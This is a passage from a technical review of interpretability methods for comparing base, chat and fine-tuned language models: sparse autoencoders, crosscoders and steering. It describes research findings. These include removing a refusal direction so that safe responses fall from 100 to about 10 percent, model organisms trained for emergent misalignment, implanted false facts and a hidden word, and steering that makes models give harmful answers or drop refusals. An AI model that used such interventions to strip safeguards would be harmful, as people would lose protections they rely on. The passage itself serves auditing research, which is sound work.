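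At layers 1, 5, 10, 14 and 23, the two SAEs performed almost identically. At layer 27, the deepest, the base SAE raised the loss noticeably more than the other, and the gap was large when the model was responding to instructions. Wolfram and Schein compared Gemma-2-9B with its instruct version and found a similar pattern, with the later layers differing most on instructions. Galichin and colleagues only tested layers up to about three quarters of the way through each network, so their results don't show whether base SAEs fail in the last layers.

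In the Dream experiment, "almost identically" is a little weaker than it sounds, for two reasons. In early layers, inserting an SAE sometimes lowered the model's loss, so a small change in loss doesn't guarantee an accurate reconstruction. Wang and colleagues also calculate explained variance by dividing the error by the mean of ‖x‖², without subtracting the average activation first. Suppose the mean of ‖x‖² is 10, of which 8 comes from a constant that is the same for every token. An SAE with an error of 0.6 would then score 94 percent, although it misses 30 percent of the actual variance. Calculating it this way would make two SAEs look more alike than they are.

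### The same dictionary, but different latents

Galichin and colleagues argue that transfer succeeds only partly because the chat model's activations are nearly the same as the base model's. They ran both models on the same web text and kept the tokens where the two activation vectors had a cosine similarity below 0.9, which was 13 to 17 percent of tokens in a typical model. On those tokens, the SAE's 100 active latents differed considerably between the two models, with between 18 and 67 in common (a Jaccard similarity of 0.1 to 0.5).

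They call this feature drift, meaning that post-training mostly keeps the existing features and changes when they become active. As further evidence, they divide the SAE's error on a chat activation by the distance between the chat and base activations, and get ratios of 0.3 to 0.7. They take a ratio below 1 to show that the SAE captures something specific to the chat model.

That is an easy test to pass on these tokens. The selected pairs have a cosine similarity of at most 0.9, so if the two activations have equal lengths, the squared distance between them is at least 20 percent of their squared length. An SAE whose squared error is 10 percent of the squared length would then have a ratio of 0.5 or lower, whatever made the activations differ. The overlap is also hard to judge without knowing how many of the 100 latents would change after a random disturbance of the same size. Latents near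 the cutoff of a TopK SAE can easily trade places, as neurons near the cutoff of a ranked list do.

Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, tracked the same contrast during training. He started four copies of Gemma 3 1B on four separate tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another (MultiNLI), school math (GSM8K), refusing harmful requests (WildJailbreak) and calling tools. The first three used 2,000 training examples each and the last only 50. Chopra then compared each model's activations and latents with those from before the training, on the same text. These are the cosine similarities at the end, for the widest SAE:

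| Task | Layer 7, activations | Layer 7, latents | Layer 22, activations | Layer 22, latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| GSM8K | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

The activations seem to change very little, while the latents change a lot in the later layer. Large constants in the activations may explain some of this difference, because they can keep cosine similarity high even when the rest changes. These SAEs subtract an offset before encoding, which can remove much of the constants, so the change would be easier to see in the latents.

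Thresholds, by contrast, exaggerate small changes, as they can in counts of active neurons, because a latent just above its threshold drops to zero if its input falls slightly. The true change is therefore probably larger than 0.96 suggests and smaller than 0.557 suggests, but we can't say where in between without a comparison to random changes of equal size.

The paper calls the starting model "base", but it was Gemma 3 1B IT, which Google had already instruction-tuned. The SAEs also came from Google's set for the instruction-tuned model. The experiment therefore shows how further training on one narrow task changes a chat model, not how a base model becomes a chat model.

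### Which latents changed?

To identify the affected latents, Chopra found the main directions in which training had moved the activations. He then pushed the original activations along each direction and recorded which latents switched on or off. For directions that switched an unusually large number of latents, he looked up descriptions of the ten that switched most often and had a language model sort them into seven categories.

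Many latents had no obvious connection to the task. At layer 22, latents for code were the largest group in both the model trained on math (25 percent) and the one trained on MultiNLI (40 percent), although neither dataset involves programming. At layer 7, half of the latents in the math model were categorized as unrelated trivia. Chopra concludes that fine-tuning is less selective than the stable activations suggest.

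The 25 percent is only five of 20 latents, and the 40 percent is four of ten. The result suggests that unrelated latents can change, but the ranking of categories could easily differ with another SAE. In the math model at layer 22, the share of unrelated trivia was 37 percent with the narrowest SAE and 15 percent with the widest.

Chopra's similarity scores show that training on refusals changed layer 22 much more than layer 7, as did training on the other tasks. Chopra nevertheless claims that refusal training affects early layers most, because it changed 30 latents at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. No other task had more at layer 7. But the method takes ten latents from every direction it flags, so these counts only show that it flagged three directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22.

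### Good reconstruction doesn't preserve a latent's meaning

The main limit of the transfer test is that a base SAE can reconstruct a chat model's activations even when the old labels on its latents would mislead someone interpreting that model. The dictionary of JavaScript, cities and dates can illustrate this. Suppose post-training creates a feature for requests that the model should refuse, and it adds (0.8, 0.4) to the residual stream. That equals 0.5 units of JavaScript plus 0.5 of cities, so a base SAE could reconstruct it without error, but the JavaScript and city latents would then activate on requests that involve neither.

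Galichin and colleagues found something like this in Gemma-2-2B. They calculated a refusal direction, which is the chat model's average activation on harmful instructions minus its average on harmless ones. Then, for the chat model and the base model separately, they chose the 64 latents of the base SAE that responded most specifically to harmful instructions. Only five latents were on both lists.

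The researchers built an approximate refusal direction from the chat model's list of latents and removed it from the chat model's activations. The share of safe responses to harmful prompts fell from 100 percent to about 10 percent. Removing a direction built from the base model's list lowered it only to about 70 percent. So latents in the base dictionary help control refusal in the chat model, but they are mostly not the ones that respond to harmful text in the base model.

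The chat template may account for part of the difference between the lists, because the researchers measured the chat model at the end of its template and the base model at a plain line break. The reconstruction was also incomplete. The approximate direction had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the real one, so it captured only about a quarter of the real direction's squared length (0.51² = 0.26). The rest may include something the base dictionary has no entry for.

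A single direction can keep its meaning from base model to chat version better than this. *Tool Calling Is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) averaged a model's activations over a few requests that call for the same tool, such as a weather service. At middle layers, averages from a base model kept most of their accuracy when used to identify the right tool in its chat version, and the reverse also worked. These averages may mainly reflect the topic of the request, though, because a separate text encoder identified the tool about as well.

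The same study shows that a direction can be readable in a base model without yet having the effect it has in the chat version. In the Gemma and Llama base models, the activations indicated the right tool even though the models were poor at naming it. An SAE could reconstruct those activations well in both the base and chat versions without showing that only the chat version uses the information.

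Some individual latents can also transfer even when the SAE as a whole transfers badly. In the follow-up to Kissane and colleagues' work, the SAE performed badly on the fine-tuned Gemma-2b, but comparisons of single latents suggested that some had kept their roles.

### Missing features and missing text

A dictionary trained on the base model is unlikely to contain a feature that arose in post-training, and its absence would barely change the usual scores. If a new feature is active on one token in a thousand and accounts for 10 percent of the variance there, omitting it adds about 0.01 percentage points to the unexplained variance. Finding such features requires a method that uses both models, such as the crosscoders examined in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025).

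A dictionary can also lack a feature because the feature was rare in the text used to train the SAE. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* compares two SAEs trained on the same model, Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat. The one trained on the Pile couldn't express the refusal direction with a few interpretable latents, and the one trained on chat data did better. Both SAEs were trained on the chat model, so the failure wasn't caused by using a base model's dictionary. A base SAE trained on web text may therefore lack a refusal latent even if the base model has the feature.

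Public SAEs for chat models differ in their training text, which may include no conversations. He et al. trained theirs directly on Qwen3's instruction-tuned models, but used educational web pages as the text. McDougall et al. used responses that the Gemma chat models had generated to real user prompts.

### Why the number of latents isn't comparable

Wu and colleagues report latent counts for base and instruction-tuned models, but caution that numbers from different SAEs aren't directly comparable. If a chat SAE has more latents about some topic than a base SAE, the difference can't simply be treated as what post-training added.

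A wider or less sparse dictionary may have separate latents for JavaScript comments and JavaScript functions, while another dictionary has one latent for both. So if the base SAE has three latents for JavaScript and the chat SAE has eight, the chat model might not represent anything new. SAEs trained with identical settings can also differ. EleutherAI, the research group behind the Pythia models, trained pairs of SAEs on one layer of Pythia-160M with the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed. When they matched the latents in each pair as closely as possible, one group had close counterparts and another didn't. A latent that appears in only one of two SAEs may therefore reflect the seed rather than a change in the model.

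McDougall and colleagues reduced this problem by starting each chat SAE from the trained base SAE and continuing its training on the chat model. According to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, every SAE for a Gemma 3 base model has a chat counterpart made this way. Latent 500 in the chat SAE starts as latent 500 in the base SAE, so researchers can compare the two directly. The shared starting point also makes the two SAEs more alike than separate training would. A latent might have barely changed because the existing solution was good enough, even if an SAE trained from scratch would have divided the features differently.

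## Which features are new in a chat model, and which only look new?

Researchers can use a crosscoder to look for features that post-training added, without comparing two separate SAEs. A crosscoder has a single dictionary for both models and measures how strongly each model uses each latent. Latents that only the chat model uses are candidates for new features.

Many features that seem to be new in the chat model are not actually new. The penalty in the original crosscoder can make a feature that both models share look like it exists only in the chat model.

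### One dictionary, two decoders

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the method. Both models read the same text, and h_base and h_chat are their residual stream vectors at the same token and layer. The encoder combines the two vectors into one list of latent activations:

f = ReLU(E_base h_base + E_chat h_chat + b)

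ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each latent j has one activation fⱼ but two decoder directions, one for each model:

ĥ_base = Σ fⱼ dⱼ,base + c_base

ĥ_chat = Σ fⱼ dⱼ,chat + c_chat

The terms b, c_base and c_chat are fixed offsets. Training minimizes

loss = ‖h_base − ĥ_base‖² + ‖h_chat − ĥ_chat‖² + λ Σ fⱼ (‖dⱼ,base‖ + ‖dⱼ,chat‖)

The last term is an L1 penalty like the one in a classic SAE, except that it multiplies each activation by the summed lengths of the latent's two decoder vectors.

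Adding the lengths of the two decoders, instead of treating them as one long vector, helps in finding differences between the models. Suppose a latent's chat decoder has length 1 and its base decoder has length 0.1. The sum is 1.1, and removing the base decoder lowers it by 0.1. The length of the combined vector is √(1² + 0.1²) ≈ 1.005, and removing the base decoder lowers it by only 0.005. Summing the lengths therefore pushes a small decoder much more strongly to zero during training, which separates the latents into clearer groups.

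To sort the latents, researchers compare the lengths of the two decoders. The relative decoder norm, as Minder and colleagues define it, is

Δ = ½ · [ 1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖) ]

A latent with a chat decoder of length 1.0 and a base decoder of length 0.9 has Δ = ½ · (1 + 0.1) = 0.55. If the base decoder's length is 0.1 instead, Δ is 0.95. Minder and colleagues call a latent base-only if Δ is at most 0.1, shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and chat-only if it is at least 0.9. A chat-only latent can therefore have a base decoder up to a fifth as long as its chat decoder.

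This measure ignores direction. A latent counts as shared if its two decoders have similar lengths, even if they point in different directions.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with one million latents on a middle layer of Anthropic's chat model Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents formed three obvious clusters, with four to five thousand specific to each model and most of the rest shared. A shared latent has two decoders, one for each model, and they nearly always pointed in similar directions. The exceptions were a few thousand shared latents, and Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the chat model uses the concepts they represent in a new way.

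Some of the base-specific latents represented conversations in which the assistant behaves in ways that Claude's training discourages. But the researchers picked their examples by hand, couldn't readily interpret most of the model-specific latents, and described the results as preliminary. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, a follow-up by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, found that model-specific latents tend to be active on more tokens and to mix more features than other latents.

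### How an old feature can look new

Minder and colleagues identified two ways in which the L1 penalty can produce false chat-only latents.

They call one of them complete shrinkage. Suppose that whenever a feature is active, it adds a vector of length 1 to the chat model's activations and a vector of length 0.25 to the base model's. Let C be the length that the crosscoder reconstructs in a given model, and let λ be 0.6. For the base model, training minimizes

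(0.25 − C)² + 0.6 · C

This expression rises as C increases from zero, so the best reconstruction leaves the feature out. For the chat model, the expression is (1 − C)² + 0.6 · C, which is lowest at C = 0.7. The base decoder shrinks to zero, so Δ is 1, even though the base model has the feature at a quarter of its strength in the chat model. Without the penalty, Δ would be 0.875, just outside the chat-only range.

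The other failure, latent decoupling, can happen even when a feature is equally strong in both models. Suppose the crosscoder represents JavaScript with one shared latent whose decoders both have length 1. When its activation is 2, the penalty (leaving out λ) is 2 · (1 + 1) = 4. The crosscoder could instead use a chat-only latent and a base-only latent, each with an activation of 2. The reconstruction is the same, and so is the penalty, 2 · (0 + 1) + 2 · (1 + 0) = 4. Because the loss doesn't favor the shared latent, JavaScript may end up in the dictionary twice, as one feature that looks new and another that looks lost.

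Splitting can even be an advantage when a feature is active on partly different text in the two models. An accurate description needs three latents, one for the text where both models have the feature and one for each model's additional text. Under the L1 penalty, just two latents, one chat-only and one base-only, achieve the same loss and leave a dictionary entry free for something else.

Minder and colleagues found 109 such pairs in their L1 crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B, each with a chat-only and a base-only latent whose decoders had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60 percent of the pairs, the two latents were active mainly in different contexts, so post-training may have changed when the feature becomes active but not its direction.

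### Checking a latent against the base model

To test whether a chat-only latent is really absent from the base model, Minder and colleagues use a method called latent scaling. They take the latent's activations and chat decoder, and calculate what multiple of the resulting vectors best fits the base model's activations:

β_base = the value of β that minimizes Σᵢ ‖β · fᵢ · d_chat − h_base,i‖²

The sum runs over tokens i. β_chat comes from the same calculation on the chat model's activations, and the ratio ν = β_base / β_chat measures how much of the latent is present in the base model. A ratio near 0 means the latent is specific to the chat model, while a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally.

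The ratio ν doesn't show whether the base model has a feature less often than the chat model or has it more weakly. For example, suppose a latent has an activation of 1 on a hundred tokens, and the chat model has the feature at full strength on all of them. If the base model has it at full strength on 70 of those tokens and not at all on the others, ν is 0.7. It is also 0.7 if the base model has the feature at 70 percent of full strength on all hundred.

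Fitting the latent separately to the crosscoder's reconstruction of the base model's activations and to the reconstruction error can show why a shared feature looked new. If the feature appears in the error, the cause is probably complete shrinkage. If it appears in the reconstruction, other latents already represent it, which suggests decoupling.

The remedy is to replace the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which limits how many latents can be active. For a batch of n tokens, BatchTopK ranks latent activations by their value times the latent's summed decoder lengths, keeps the top n · k, and sets the rest to zero. A small base decoder then has no direct penalty on it, so training doesn't push it to zero. Splitting JavaScript into two latents also becomes wasteful because it uses two of the available places instead of one.

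### How many candidates survived?

Minder and colleagues trained both types of crosscoder on layer 13 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, using a mixture of web text and conversations. Each crosscoder had 73,728 latents, of which about 100 were active per token. They classified the latents as follows:

| Category | L1 crosscoder | BatchTopK crosscoder |
|---|---|---|
| Base-only | 1,437 | 5 |
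| Shared | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Chat-only | 3,176 | 134 |

The L1 crosscoder seems to find far more new features, but 2,132 of its 3,176 chat-only latents had a ratio ν above 0.6. Only one of the BatchTopK crosscoder's 134 did. The researchers repeated the comparison on four other pairs of models, counting a latent as false if its ratio was above 0.6:

| Models compared | L1: specific to the later model | L1: false | BatchTopK: specific to the later model | BatchTopK: false |
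|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 1 latent |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13 latents |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 2 latents |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, before and after medical training | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | None |
| Qwen 1.5B reasoning model, before and after further reinforcement learning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | None |

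A cutoff of 0.6 is lenient, since a latent can pass even if the base model has half as much of it as the chat model does. When Minder and colleagues required both the reconstruction ratio and the error ratio to be below 0.2, only 13 of the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only latents for Gemma passed.

The researchers also applied this stricter test to the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest relative norms, and 301 passed. Only 134 latents in that crosscoder are classed as chat-only, so at least 167 others are also largely absent from the base model. The figure of 134 therefore depends on the researchers' choice of cutoff and isn't a count of the features that post-training added.

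BatchTopK may also hide some real differences, because it ranks latents by their combined usefulness to both models. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model, for a total of 1.2, would take precedence over a latent that reduces the error by 1.0 in the chat model and does nothing for the base model. They tried selecting the active latents separately for each model, which produced more chat-only latents but also more decoupling, and no more genuine chat-only latents than before.

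Latents classed as shared can also change between the base and chat models. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, only 61 percent of shared latents had base and chat decoders with a cosine similarity above 0.9. The others had similar strengths in the two models but pointed in somewhat different directions.

### What do the surviving latents respond to?

Most of the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only latents that Minder and colleagues could interpret concern the user's request or how the model should respond to it. One latent responds to personal questions, especially about the model itself. Its highest activation was 57 on "When were you scared?" and 16 on "When are people scared?" Another responds to requests for information that the model can't have. It is active when a user asks for the current price of gold but not when the user asks what determines that price.

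Other latents respond to false statements by the user, missing information, jokes, requests for a summary, or the requested length of the answer. Several concern refusals but have different triggers. One activates on a request for bomb-making instructions but not on an insult about French people, while another does the reverse.

The researchers tested these two latents by steering, which means adding a latent's decoder direction to the residual stream and observing how the output changes. They asked the chat model how to make cheese. When they steered with the latent for dangerous instructions, the model at first declined and mentioned safety precautions. With the latent for stereotypes, it warned about harmful generalizations. In both cases, it then gave information about cheese. The two latents evidently affect what kind of refusal the model writes, although the one for stereotypes worked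 best at five times its maximum observed activation.

About 40 percent of the chat-only latents are active mainly on the special tokens of the chat template. The share of a latent's activations that fall on these tokens ranges from 16 percent for one that detects false statements to 97 percent for one that is active after the model has refused a request.

A crosscoder trained on text without a template would probably miss some of these latents. Minder and colleagues also examined an L1 crosscoder that another team had trained on the same layer of the same two models, without Gemma's template. Only 1.6 percent of its latents were chat-only, compared with 4.3 percent in Minder and colleagues' own crosscoder. The other team's crosscoder also had less than a quarter as many latents, so the missing template may explain only part of the difference.

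### Do these latents account for chat behavior?

A latent can be specific to the chat model and still have little effect on what the model writes. To measure the effect, Minder and colleagues took the base model's middle-layer activations on 512 conversations, added the contributions of selected latents, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They then used KL divergence to measure how far the resulting next-token probabilities were from those of the unmodified chat model, with zero meaning identical.

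Replacing the base model's whole reconstruction with the chat model's reduced the divergence by 59 percent over full responses and by 78 percent over the first nine tokens measured. The measurements excluded the first token of each response. The crosscoder thus captures much of what distinguishes the two models at the start of a response, where they differ most.

The test also compared two halves of the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest relative norms. Adding the half with the higher norms reduced the early divergence by 50 percent, and adding the other half reduced it by 6 percent. So in this crosscoder, latents with higher relative norms matter more for chat behavior. In the L1 crosscoder, the latents with the highest norms did no better than the others. Ranking the L1 latents by latent scaling instead worked nearly as well as BatchTopK, which suggests that the L1 crosscoder had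 found useful latents among many false ones.

We can't attribute the 50 percent reduction to the 134 chat-only latents alone, because it came from 1,588 latents, most of which aren't chat-only. The template also matters. When the researchers used the chat model's activations at template tokens and the base model's everywhere else, the result was as close to the chat model as with the best half of the latents, or slightly closer.

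The dictionary also misses much of the difference. Over full responses, the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct reduced the divergence slightly more than the part it reconstructed. Minder and colleagues studied only middle layers of fairly small models, so other layers might give different results.

Even a chat-only latent that passes every test may represent a feature the base model already had. Suppose both models represent JavaScript in the same direction, but only the chat model activates it when a user asks in plain English for a button that changes color. The crosscoder can represent this difference with a chat-only latent that is active on such requests. Latent scaling will then confirm that the base model lacks the feature on those tokens, although it has the feature elsewhere. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that crosscoders can't distinguish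 features learned in post-training from existing features that now activate in new contexts.

### Small changes from narrow fine-tuning

The BatchTopK crosscoder found no latents specific to the later model in the medical and reasoning comparisons. Training had presumably changed something, so this result probably reflects a limit of the method.

In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) explain why ordinary crosscoders miss changes from narrow fine-tuning (further training on one task or topic). The feature behind a new behavior may be active on few tokens and contribute little to the activations, even when it has a large effect on what the model does. Reconstructing common features accurately reduces the crosscoder's error more, so those features take up the limited number of active latents.

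Kassem and colleagues made three changes. They reserved 20 percent of the dictionary for shared latents, which receive a larger budget of active latents, and left the other 80 percent for differences. They also added a term to the loss that directly rewards predicting the difference between the two models' activations:

delta loss = ‖(h_tuned − h_start) − Σ fⱼ (dⱼ,tuned − dⱼ,start)‖²

Only non-shared latents contribute to this sum, because when a latent has the same decoder in both models, the two decoders cancel out. To reduce this part of the loss, training has to find latents whose decoders differ, even if they hardly improve the overall reconstruction.

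Finally, Kassem and colleagues changed the training text. They used the starting model to respond to half of 200,000 general prompts and the fine-tuned model to respond to the other half, then ran both models on all the prompts and responses. The fine-tuned model's responses are more likely than ordinary web text to contain traces of the new behavior, so the features for that behavior should be active more often.

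The method was tested on ten model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known peculiarity. Two had learned false facts from synthetic documents, for example that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F for cakes. One played a guessing game where it had to hint at the word "gold" without revealing it, and another had learned to prefer cats from training on number sequences. The other six showed emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad advice leads to harmful answers on other subjects.

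For each organism, Kassem and colleagues took the three non-shared latents with the highest relative norms and checked whether any was both related to the peculiarity and changed the model's behavior when they steered with it. Delta-Crosscoder found such a latent for all ten organisms. An earlier variant with designated shared latents did so for six, and an ordinary BatchTopK crosscoder did so for four or five (the paper gives both numbers for one version).

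For the false facts, steering made the model bring up baking or a Kansas abortion vote in answer to unrelated questions, but for the preference for cats, the effects on such questions were weak and inconsistent. In most organisms, only the highest-ranked of the three latents had a systematic effect, so even the top of the list contains latents that don't explain the behavior.

Kassem and colleagues also ran the method on two identical copies of a Llama chat model. The relative norms of the non-shared latents stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method found no false differences. This is a fairly easy test, since the activations of identical models never differ. A comparison with a copy that had received a little harmless training would better show how often false alarms occur in practice.

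They had included each organism's fine-tuning data when it was available, which an outside auditor usually wouldn't have. When they left it out in two settings, they still recovered latents with the same kinds of effects. They also compared their method with the Activation Difference Lens, in which an AI agent repeatedly queries a model and examines its activations without using a dictionary. An AI grader scored the two methods similarly on three of the four kinds of organism and scored the Activation Difference Lens higher on the fourth, a preference for cats. A crosscoder is therefore not the only way to find such changes, although its output is easier to inspect without further queries.

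Many of the latents also worked in the starting model, which was usually already a chat model. The starting model normally rejected the false claim about oven temperature, but it endorsed the claim when the researchers steered it with the latent from the fine-tuned model. Steering it with the misalignment latent made it give harmful answers. Kassem and colleagues conclude that the direction for misalignment was already available and that fine-tuning activated it.

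The conclusion is plausible but hard to prove by steering. Fine-tuning leaves most of the later layers nearly unchanged, so a vector that steers one model toward text about baking should often do the same in the other. Steering therefore shows that the starting model can respond to the direction, but not whether it ever used it.

### Comparing chat models from different families

A crosscoder can compare models with unrelated weights, and even models whose vectors differ in size. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compared two pairs of chat models from different developers: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, and GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. For each pair, they trained a crosscoder on about 100 million aligned positions from the models' middle layers, half from web text and half from conversations.

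The dedicated feature crosscoder divides its dictionary before training into latents for model A, latents for model B and shared latents. It reconstructs each model using only that model's own latents and the shared ones. In an ordinary crosscoder, even the latents that lean most toward one model still have a nonzero decoder for the other. Among the 500 that leaned most toward Llama, the Qwen decoder was typically about an eighth as long as the Llama decoder. In the dedicated version, latents assigned only to Llama have a Qwen decoder of exactly zero length.

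They first tried the method on artificial data with 2,048 concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one of two simulated models. The dedicated version recovered more of these 102 than an ordinary crosscoder, but it usually produced more false positives. That tradeoff makes sense for safety audits because investigators can discard a false lead but may never learn about a difference they missed.

The number of exclusive latents doesn't measure how different two models are, because researchers choose it in advance. The dictionary for Llama and Qwen had 131,072 latents, and the main experiments set aside 5 percent of them, or about 6,550, for differences. That number would be the same whether the models differed in ten ways or ten thousand. Jiralerspong and Bricken report that most of these latents don't correspond to meaningful differences in behavior, and they recommend the method as a way to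 find candidates for further testing.

The candidates that held up included a latent in Qwen for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's positions. Qwen normally refused to answer questions about Tiananmen Square, but it produced something like propaganda when steered toward the latent and a more truthful answer when steered away from it. Other Qwen latents concerned Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending abroad. In Llama, the researchers found a latent for American exceptionalism. Steering toward it turned a balanced answer into a claim of American superiority.

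In GPT-OSS-20B, Jiralerspong and Bricken found a latent that made the model say it was ChatGPT and another that controlled refusals on copyright grounds. Steering toward the copyright latent made the model refuse even to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Steering away from it removed the refusals, but in most cases the model then made up text instead of reciting the protected work. Earlier research had led them to expect the political latents, but they hadn't known about the copyright difference beforehand. It is therefore the best evidence that the method can find something nobody was looking for.

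To check whether a latent was exclusive to one model, they trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, without using the crosscoder. They translated the latent's direction through this map and steered each model with its own version. An AI judge rated the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5, and the exclusivity score was 6 minus that rating. The main latents they report all scored 5, the maximum. In a further test over 30 prompts, steering with the political latents had strong effects in the model that had the latent and almost none in the other.

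A high score means that the translated direction didn't have the same effect. The other model may lack the feature, or the linear map may have translated it badly. Jiralerspong and Bricken treat the score as a proxy and limit their claim to representations. Llama may well be able to describe the Communist Party's positions, but their method found no direction in Llama that works like Qwen's.

The broad latent for Communist Party alignment appeared in all three training runs, each with a different random seed. The latents for American exceptionalism and the narrower Chinese topics each appeared in two of the three, so a single run can miss a real difference.

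They found a similar latent for Communist Party alignment in the DeepSeek model and call this a replication. But that model is built on Qwen3-8B, as its name indicates, so it may have inherited the feature. The result shows that the method can find the feature again in a related model, but it is weaker evidence that DeepSeek's own training produced the feature.

### When post-training is the object of study

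Dravid and colleagues wanted to know what independently trained models share, so post-training is a confound for them. If GPT-OSS has learned to refuse copyright requests and another model hasn't, the difference reflects a developer's policy and only adds noise to their measurement.

Jiralerspong and Bricken wanted to know how the models people use differ, so for them the copyright latent is a finding. Comparing only base models could have removed it. The models also don't have to be independent, and an auditor may learn the most by comparing a chat model with its previous version.

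Comparing chat models can also show what they share. Jiralerspong and Bricken found a direction for sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, in Llama without using the crosscoder. They then translated it into Qwen using only shared latents, and steering with the translated direction produced very similar behavior. So at least some directions can carry over between chat models from different developers, even if their individual neurons match poorly.

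A comparison of two chat models also can't establish that post-training caused a difference. Qwen's political latent could come from pretraining text, instruction tuning or preference training, and Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claim about its origin. A researcher could check whether the two base models differ in the same way. If Qwen's base model already has the latent and Llama's doesn't, post-training wasn't needed to create it, though it may have changed when the latent is active. If the difference appears only between the chat versions, post-training becomes the more likely source, provided the search of the base models used several seeds and text on the same political topics.

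## Do instruction tuning and preference or reward training change features differently?

The earlier comparisons of base and chat models mostly measured the combined effect of instruction tuning (SFT) and preference or reward training. One hypothesis is that SFT creates features or moves them to new directions, while reward optimization mostly keeps existing features and changes how the model uses them.

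SFT and reinforcement learning may change features differently because they train on text from different sources. The text in SFT often comes from a person or a stronger model, and it can contain things the trained model would almost never write. If the model gives a token a probability of 0.001, the loss on that token is 6.9, so training pushes hard to make it more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the responses itself. If it uses a certain method in one of every thousand attempts at a problem, eight attempts will include that method less than 1 percent of the time, and training can't reward a method that never appears. Reinforcement learning should therefore mostly change how often the model does things it can already do.

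This argument doesn't cover DPO, which usually trains on a fixed set of responses that other models may have written. Even so, an early result supporting the hypothesis came from DPO. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Lee, Bai and colleagues found that after DPO made a model less toxic, the components that produced toxic text remained, but the model used them less.

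### Which features belong to which kind of training?

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, compared the two kinds of training directly. They trained two base models, Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B, separately with SFT and with reinforcement learning on the same 47,000 math problems. For SFT, they used full solutions written by a larger chat model, Qwen3-32B, and kept only those with correct final answers. For reinforcement learning, they used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), here a form of RLVR, with eight attempts per problem and a reward based only on the final answer.

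Both kinds of training made the models better at math, but they had different effects on other subjects. The table gives accuracy in percent on one math benchmark and two others.

| Model | Benchmark | Base | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | MATH500 | 26.0 | 68.4 | 77.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | CommonsenseQA | 20.1 | 19.6 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | SciQ (science) | 78.5 | 51.8 | 89.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH500 | 40.0 | 69.2 | 71.4 |
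| Qwen2.5-7B | CommonsenseQA | 77.6 | 30.1 | 76.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SciQ (science) | 86.9 | 79.4 | 90.7 |

To find out which features changed, Shi and colleagues trained a crosscoder on the middle layers of all three versions of a model at once. Two separate crosscoders, one for each trained version and the base model, would have had different dictionaries. A latent specific to the SFT model in the first couldn't then be looked up in the second. With a single dictionary, each latent has three decoders, and the model attribution score measures how much of their total size belongs to one model:

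MAS_SFT = ‖d_SFT‖₁ / (‖d_base‖₁ + ‖d_SFT‖₁ + ‖d_RL‖₁)

Here ‖d‖₁, the norm of a decoder, is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. If a latent's decoder norms are 0.2 for the base model, 1.5 for the SFT model and 0.3 for the RL model, its scores are 0.10, 0.75 and 0.15. A latent with equal norms in all three models scores one third for each.

The SFT scores have a long tail of high values, while far fewer latents score high for the RL model. Shi and colleagues show these results as histograms without counts, so we can't say how many features were specific to each model. They also trained crosscoders on pairs of models. In those, SFT produced many latents that the base model barely used and some that only the base model used. RL produced few of either kind. The pattern was similar when they started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, already a chat model.

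These histograms probably overstate how many features SFT creates. The crosscoders used the L1 penalty, which can shrink a shared feature's decoder in the model where the feature is weaker, making the feature look new. If SFT strengthens an old feature fourfold, the crosscoder may show it as an SFT feature, although under the hypothesis this is a change in use. Shi and colleagues don't report a check like latent scaling, which Minder and colleagues used to find such cases.

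The crosscoder's training text may also make SFT features easier to find. Half of its 400 million tokens came from reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, and the other half from general text. The SFT model had learned to imitate another model's long reasoning, so the reasoning half probably activated its new features often. A feature that activates mainly on the RL model's own style of solution would have had fewer chances to appear.

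### Do features form at different speeds?

Shi and colleagues also saved each model at five points during training and trained a separate crosscoder to compare each checkpoint with the base model. For each checkpoint, they listed the 50 latents most specific to the trained model. The SFT lists overlapped heavily from early in training onward, while consecutive RL lists shared almost no latents until near the end. They conclude that the set of features stabilizes quickly during SFT but keeps changing during RL.

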